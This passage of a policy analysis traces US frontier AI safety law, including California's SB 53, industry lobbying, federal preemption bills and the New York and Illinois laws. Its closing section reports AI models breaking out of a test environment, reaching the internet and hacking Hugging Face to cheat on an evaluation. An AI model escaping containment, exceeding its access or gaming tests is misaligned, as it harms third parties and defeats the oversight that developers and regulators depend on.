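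The terms of these agreements can also change without California's consent. In the May 2026 announcement, NIST said the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The new terms may be better, since they allow classified testing. But if California had accepted the 2024 agreements in place of its own law, the Commerce Department could have changed part of the state's safety policy.

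The European code is a much more serious candidate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess their models, and submit a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

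Lehane tied compliance to signing the code rather than following it, and did not say what would happen if a company signed and then broke it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Act would still apply to a company that withdrew, but California could not enforce it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was not due to gain the power to demand information or recall a model until August 2, 2026. SB 53 took effect seven months earlier.

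The AI Act also covers only models offered in Europe. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February. SB 53 is not aimed at models like Sora, but a developer could release a more dangerous model in the United States first. Until the European release, Californians would be using a model that European regulators had no power over.

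Publication is the other large difference. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* says that companies make their European disclosures privately to an agency, while SB 53's are less detailed but public. This slightly understates the code's requirements, which include public summaries in some circumstances. The basic contrast still holds, and it matters because outside researchers and journalists can compare a company's framework with what the company does only if the framework is public.

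### When a state should accept someone else's rules

The case for recognizing equivalent rules is good, and Lehane could have made it better than he did. Writing up the same assessment twice wastes scarce experts' time, and a company that has actually met a stricter rule elsewhere gives the public nothing extra by filling in California's form.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has for years let some foreign dealers in swaps, a type of financial contract, follow their home country's rules instead of American ones, but only after finding that the foreign rules are comparable. It can still act against a dealer that breaks them. Lehane's proposal did not require a finding that the federal agreements were comparable to California's rules, and it left the state no power to act against a company that broke its agreement.

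The final text of SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard in place of the state's, but only for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it does not have to report to California if that standard does not require it. But a developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. If the standard later becomes too weak, the office must revoke the designation.

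Neither of Lehane's substitutes would qualify, because the European code is not federal and a testing agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document. The clause could, however, give voluntary federal guidance more force than it has under federal law. If CAISI published guidance advising developers to report incidents within ten days, California could designate it. A developer that opted in and then missed the deadline could owe the state a penalty, even though CAISI could not impose one.

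Lima-Strong reported that OpenAI nevertheless welcomed what it called "a critical path toward harmonization" with Washington. That description overstates the clause, which leaves the requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protections unchanged. OpenAI could fairly complain that the clause does not recognize European incident reports, which may be due sooner than California's.

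Legislators avoided some duplication in other ways. When the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must align them with federal ones where that fits the law's purpose. SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so the legislature accepted the patchwork argument for local rules within California.

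### Anthropic's endorsement and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, five days before the final vote. Like OpenAI, it said it would prefer federal rules, and it had its own agreement with CAISI, but it did not ask California to accept that agreement in place of the bill. It said it endorsed the bill because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, made the same point on X and added that, without a federal standard, the bill was "a solid blueprint for AI governance."

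Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was firmer than Dario Amodei's letter on SB 1047, but the bill was much easier to support. Anthropic praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and legislators had removed the independent audits a few days before the endorsement. Anthropic had, however, changed its position on whistleblowers. In 2024 it wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements or breaches of a company's framework. With SB 53, it welcomed protection for those who reported a substantial danger to the public, whether or not the company had broken a rule.

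Anthropic also argued that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. It wanted later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards and to let regulators update the requirements.

In October, two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually at their competitors' expense. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of where AI was heading. He also called Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

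Amodei answered a week later. He said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He repeated that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard.

Amodei had the stronger argument in this exchange as far as SB 53 is concerned. A law that keeps out competitors has to burden them, and nearly all of SB 53's burden falls on Anthropic and rivals of similar size or larger. The revenue threshold exempts even some very rich laboratories. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell. It could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework. This exemption is arguably a defect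 in the law, but a company trying to block new competitors would want such laboratories covered.

Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for state regulation. Most state AI bills concerned matters such as deepfakes and hiring, and Wiener had been working on frontier AI safety since 2023. In 2024, Anthropic asked him to weaken his bill.

The suspicion is more reasonable when applied to future rules. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and several other developers already did, so the law required little change from it, and each more detailed rule it asks for might suit its existing practices better than a rival's. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz thought even SB 53 risked "entrenching the biggest players" because it regulated how companies develop the technology. That exaggerates the effect of a law made up mostly of disclosure duties, but it could be a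 fair objection to a stricter one. OpenAI faced the same objection in August 2026, when it wanted California to strengthen SB 53. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the added costs could create a regulatory "moat."

### Meta's position

Meta's public statements on SB 53 were mildly favorable. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company supported regulation that balances guardrails with innovation and that "SB 53 is a step in that direction." He added that the bill had areas for improvement, which *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025) does not list. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

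AI News' *California governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* (2025), however, reported that Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and Industry Insider put both among its "largest and most vocal opponents." "Vocal" does not fit Meta's public statements, but the lobbying is easier to believe, since a company can ask for amendments or for the bill's defeat while its spokesman stays polite. Wiener told Zeff that some large laboratories, which he did not name, were not supporting the bill but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047.

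Meta belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 53. That August, Meta also announced a California political committee to back candidates friendly to the AI industry, and complained that the state's regulatory climate could stifle innovation. None of this shows what Meta told legislators about the bill. The evidence suggests that Meta would have preferred no bill but could accept this one.

Meta's softer tone on SB 53 makes sense because the bill doesn't raise Meta's best objection to SB 1047, which was that it would be liable for what others did to a model after downloading it. Under SB 53, Meta can still publish a model's weights if it has assessed the risks under its own framework and summarized the results. It had published that framework before the law required one.

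## Federal attempts to override state laws since December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, ten weeks after SB 53 became law. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws. Trump therefore relied on lawsuits, federal grants and instructions to agencies.

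### The December 2025 order

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's executive order, combines the patchwork argument with the China argument, though it does not name China. Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with "adversaries," that its companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation," and that fifty regulatory regimes made compliance harder, particularly for startups. When the order was issued, California was the only state with a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and most of that law's duties did not apply to startups. Jason Kwon had argued in 2024 that such risks were too serious to leave to the states, but the order does not mention them or specify who, if anyone, should regulate them.

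The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. Trump suggested several legal grounds for the lawsuits, including conflict with existing federal regulations. That ground is weak against SB 53 because no federal regulation covers the safety of frontier models. The First Amendment is a better ground, since SB 53 works mainly by making companies publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to express opinions on catastrophic risk. But much of what SB 53 requires is factual, such as the results of a company's own tests, and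 courts give states more freedom to require facts than opinions.

The order also revived Senator Cruz's idea of using broadband money to pressure states. As far as federal law allowed, states with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the part of their broadband allocation left after they had paid for networks. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted.

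Trump's order took only preparatory steps toward federal rules that would replace state laws. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models and two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress. The recommendation could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI. The order did not include a similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

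Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026, but the order did not stop the states that mattered most to frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect that month, New York amended its RAISE Act in March instead of repealing it, and Illinois enacted its own law in July. The threat of losing grants may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

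Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had been pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules since at least August 2025. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote a letter opposing the plan. She cited Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and favorable remarks about the law from OpenAI and Meta as evidence that leading developers thought California was going in the right direction (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The endorsement is good evidence of Anthropic's view, but the remarks are weaker evidence of OpenAI's and Meta's, since both companies had reportedly lobbied against SB 53.

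The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) called Anthropic's preference for federal rules a departure from its earlier approach, although Dario Amodei had already leaned toward federal rules in his 2024 letter to Governor Newsom. Trump's order did not meet Amodei's condition that a federal standard bind developers before it replaced state laws.

### The March 2026 request to Congress

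In January, a coalition asked Congress for temporary preemption in a letter published by Independent Women (2026). The coalition warned that "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatened national security as well as the economy and, like the moratorium's supporters, cited a count of state bills.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20. The main one, quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), was that Congress should preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these included laws that regulate AI development. The White House reasoned that development crosses state lines by nature and bears on foreign policy and national security. Kwon had made the same argument, but only about catastrophic risk rather than all AI development.

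Just Security, a legal journal, put state safety laws first among the targets, including laws that impose reporting duties on frontier developers and laws that could make developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta had objected to such liability.

The request gave much less detail about what would replace these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) counts more than two dozen recommendations under five headings: child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Catastrophic risk was not a heading, and the White House did not explain how to turn its proposals into legislation. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, stresses that the request was non-binding and gave federal agencies no instructions. On frontier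 safety, the request had the same defect as the 2025 moratorium, because it asked Congress to take power from the states without proposing comparable duties for developers.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that did propose such duties. Obernolte had defended the 2025 moratorium and Trahan had opposed it. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan joined Obernolte because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April with an unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that a policy for such a powerful technology would last only if both parties wrote it.

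The 269-page draft included $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft's frontier rules copied much of SB 53, including its safety frameworks and deadlines for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that developers would also have to report incidents that caused no harm. This would close a gap in SB 53, which doesn't require developers to report a stolen model unless the theft causes harm.

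Audits were the largest addition. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check whether it had followed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois also requires audits, but Bullock doubts they will work well. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules to prevent this. Under the draft, CAISI could set minimum standards, ban conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's license.

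Federal rules could also improve the documents that companies publish, because the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard of quality. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

The draft therefore addressed much of the complaint that the 2025 moratorium offered no federal rule. It resembled the federal transparency standard that Amodei had proposed that summer, but added audits. Its freeze on state laws lasted three years instead of the moratorium's ten. It included the preemption that OpenAI's Lehane had requested, but with compulsory duties instead of the voluntary partnership he had suggested.

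The federal rules would have protected whistleblowers only for reporting violations of federal law, not for reporting dangers that broke no law. They also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate and the company did nothing. Bullock reports that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix both problems.

The reach of the freeze was the harder problem. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and development included training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. It would almost certainly have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though the draft had federal equivalents for most of their provisions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Trahan's office also expected the draft to displace California's law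 on training-data summaries. Bullock adds a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly state laws on children's chatbots that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model.

States probably could not have avoided the freeze by rewording their laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. A court could similarly treat a rule on offering chatbots as a rule on training them. The complaint made in 2025 still applied to these other laws, since Congress would have removed them without replacing them.

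MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling." Bullock had a similar worry about laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter."

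### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In early June, Trump signed an order on AI security that set up a voluntary program for testing models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a continuation of his December order. On June 12, eight days after Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the federal government showed that it could act without any such law when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model, which has abilities similar to Mythos's, three days earlier.

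Export law normally controls goods and technology leaving the country, but it can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users of Fable 5 from other users, so in practice it had to withdraw the model entirely. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concludes that the result is a de facto licensing system, despite the June order's disclaimer.

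The episode supports one part of the national-security argument. The federal government stopped the public release of a model within days over a security concern, which no state could have done under the frontier laws then in force. Bullock also thinks that only the federal government can run very complex national-security projects, and that it needs to build expertise before a crisis because it cannot do so in a few days.

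Authority and expertise are of limited use without a procedure. Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise, improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and gave Anthropic no due process. The White House had spent the previous months dismissing national-security risks from AI and trying to preempt the state laws that addressed them. Bullock takes no position on whether the withdrawal was justified, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. Even if it was justified, the next developer would still have no published standard to prepare for. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

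This outcome is awkward for OpenAI because its CEO, Sam Altman, had told senators a year earlier that prior government approval would be "disastrous." Developers then faced something close to such approval, without the specific tests he had proposed in 2023.

The withdrawal is also relevant to the China argument. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, about a fifth of the three-month American lead over Chinese open models. The national lead did not shrink by that much, because other American models remained on sale. But the federal government had caused the kind of delay to a frontier model that Lehane had warned state laws might cause. SB 53 gives California no power to order a model's withdrawal.

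### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes it as a response to criticism of the earlier draft. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the preemption clause.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
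|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No time limit in the preemption section |
| Main federal regulator | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | Large frontier developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

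The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI, which removes one of the strongest objections to the draft. King quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that the bill is an improvement, but objects that it still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

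Preemption is narrower in this version but could last much longer. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas it covers. King reads this as a limit on new state laws, which would not affect SB 53 and its successors. But "new" could also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case most of those laws would be preempted. The sponsors promise a "uniform national standard" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which fits the second reading better. Under that reading, states could lose their power to require safety frameworks as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish the frameworks it requires.

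The three areas are also an odd choice if the aim is to spare developers the most burdensome rules, because disclosure, audits and incident reports are among the lighter requirements states have tried. A law like SB 1047, with its duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, does not clearly fall within any of the three. A court might still find that such a law conflicted with the federal system, but the federal bill lacks the explicit protection from liability that OpenAI wanted in 2025.

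King points out that a laboratory that spends more than $10 billion before it has any revenue would be exempt from the strictest assessments, because they apply only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds. SB 53's revenue threshold leaves a similar gap for laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence.

Section 8 would replace improvised action, like that taken in June, with a fixed procedure. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable 90-day periods under a final order. The secretary would have to notify Congress of each order, publish final orders, and give the developer a hearing if it asked for one. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic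 risk.

These protections would be weakest for a short suspension. If the June order had been issued under this bill and Anthropic had requested a hearing the same day, a ruling might not have been due until July 12, eleven days after the company got its models back. In the meantime, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An administration could also try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for its action, such as ordinary export policy.

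Under the bill, releasing a model's weights is a change that may require Meta to do a new risk assessment. The bill does not make Meta automatically liable for what others do with the weights. An emergency order would be much less effective against an open model than against Fable 5, because it could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

By September the bill had not moved beyond its referral to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on developing AI would cost America its "edge to China." The FRONTIER Act would not impose such a moratorium. His remark shows that the China argument can be used against federal rules as readily as against state ones. Trahan used national security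 in nearly the opposite way from Kwon. She wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

### Campaign money and the new Congress

Companies and investors had meanwhile taken the dispute over preemption into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. Meta funded separate groups for state races, including the American Technology Excellence Project, citing the growing patchwork of state laws and the need to keep America ahead in technology.

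In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group co-founded by Carson. The group opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, which is close to Anthropic's position. Anthropic also stood to benefit because it already largely follows the rules its donation supported.

Leading the Future's advocacy arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy. When the group chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target in a race for Congress, it said that laws like his would slow America down and help China win. But the group's advertisements against him in New York attacked his past work at the data company Palantir and Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities. The group evidently thought these attacks would move Democratic voters more than a warning about differing state laws. Public First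 Action also invoked China when it backed Republican Senator Pete Ricketts for his efforts to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption, since the advertisements were often about other subjects and groups on both sides could pick candidates who were likely to win anyway. The results may matter more to politicians, who now have less reason to fear the industry's campaign spending.

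The new Congress takes office in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top that Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of his party's efforts on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

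According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Since December 2025, Trump has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and most Democrats would demand binding duties for developers in return. In September he was still dismissing warnings about catastrophic AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

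## OpenAI's turn to state laws in New York, Illinois and California

While Congress argued over preemption, OpenAI began asking states to pass frontier safety laws. Chris Lehane, by then its chief global affairs officer, explained the plan in May 2026 in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He wanted several large states to "mirror each other" so that their laws would in effect become a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism." California and New York already had such laws, and Illinois was next.

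Lehane said he would still prefer a federal law. But he thought Democratic states, particularly California, were going to regulate AI anyway, so only the kind of rules they would write was undecided. Fourteen months earlier, he had asked the White House for relief from hundreds of state bills.

Lehane modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. The frontier AI laws also limit enforcement, since only a state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. Lehane answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because government oversight would give the public more confidence in AI.

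### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," in a memorandum that DWT quotes. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators negotiated the return of some stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 and the agreed rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

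The rewrite made the law much milder. It cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The rewrite kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Lehane, who disagrees with Calvin about whether OpenAI improved the law, gave a roughly similar account of what it did. He said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through the governors, who worried that strict rules would cost their states a share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson said no single stakeholder had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not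 comment.

Lehane now lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported." This fairly describes OpenAI's view of the finished laws but leaves out the earlier lobbying. Leading the Future, the political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, was still campaigning against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when Lehane spoke to Politico.

In June 2025 Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the company had no official position on the New York bill, but he complained that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other sponsor, replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law once Hochul signed it. Meta appears to have taken no public position on the RAISE Act or on the law that Illinois later passed.

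### OpenAI's first choice in Illinois

In April 2026, a month before Lehane described reverse federalism, OpenAI supported a very different Illinois bill. Under SB 3444, a frontier developer would not have been liable when its model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection also covered cases where a model materially enabled someone to make or use a CBRN weapon (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

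The bill centered on a recklessness standard. A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, but reckless only if it disregards a serious risk it knows about. A company that carelessly failed to run an obvious biological-weapons test could therefore have kept its protection if it had published the right documents. SB 1047 had sought to hold such a company responsible for its carelessness.

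Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low bar, since companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are often liable regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible." Weil is not neutral, having worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, but the precedent of nuclear power supports his criticism. Congress limited reactor operators' liability in 1957 and in return required them to carry insurance to compensate victims, whereas SB 3444, as described in these reports, mainly required developers to produce documents.

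In its testimony for the bill, OpenAI repeated the patchwork argument and called for harmonization with federal systems, PPC Land reported. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed its own law. A developer could qualify for liability protection through an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its model, according to The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*. Lehane had offered the White House a similar exchange in March 2025, but with Congress providing the protection instead of Illinois.

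Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The bill would have protected Anthropic too, but opposing it was consistent with the company's 2024 proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required a public safety and child protection plan and an incident reporting system. It also made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so this clause would have cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI, whose chatbot is popular with teenagers.

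### Illinois SB 315

By May, OpenAI had endorsed a third bill, SB 315. Anthropic also supported it, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

SB 315 copies most of SB 53 and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

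The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Since developers choose most of their own precautions, a company with an undemanding framework could pass. An auditor would still catch a company that published an impressive framework and ignored it, which a state lawyer reading the company's website could easily miss.

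The Act also expressly preserves all rights and remedies under existing law. People harmed in a catastrophe could therefore still sue for negligence, which SB 3444 would have prevented in many cases. OpenAI had wanted to restrict this liability in April but accepted the bill in May.

Calvin was pleasantly surprised because he had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to match California and New York by leaving out the audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard," while Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset."

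The law's sponsors did not present it as OpenAI's strategy. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." Representative Daniel Didech compared the law to the safeguards governments had adopted for cars, electricity and air travel, which they had neither banned nor left unregulated.

### How far the three laws conflict

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard." They share a template, including the same definition of a frontier model and virtually the same definition of catastrophic risk.

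| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
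| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |
| When a federal standard can replace the state's | If its rules on reporting incidents are equivalent | If its rules on reporting incidents are equivalent | Only if it also matches Illinois on risk assessment and audits |

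No requirement in the table makes a developer do something in one state that another state forbids. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it has to send the report to different agencies. The differences in penalties do not change what a developer must do. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but a developer can publish that version everywhere.

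If a company needs 1,000 hours to comply with California's law, SB 53, and can reuse 90 percent of that work in each of the other two states, complying with all three laws takes 1,200 hours rather than 3,000. The Illinois audit adds work, but it is a single audit, and most of what the auditor checks would also show whether the company was complying with SB 53.

The audit requirement in the last row of the table is more likely to cause trouble. If a federal agency published good rules on reporting incidents but did not require audits, California and New York could let developers follow those rules in place of their own. Illinois could not, so developers would still have to report there separately. The Illinois clause gives Congress a reason to include audits in a federal law, but some duplication will remain until Congress does so.

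The laws could also diverge. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking, which could let officials add details that the California and Illinois laws lack. So far, though, other states have mostly copied the template. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted similar whistleblower protections with the same computing and revenue thresholds. The patchwork of catastrophic-risk laws that companies predicted in 2024 and 2025 has not appeared.

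### The August request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the breach fell outside California's disclosure rules, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

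This was a gap in SB 53, under which most incidents count only if someone is hurt. SB 1047 might well have covered the breach. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident.

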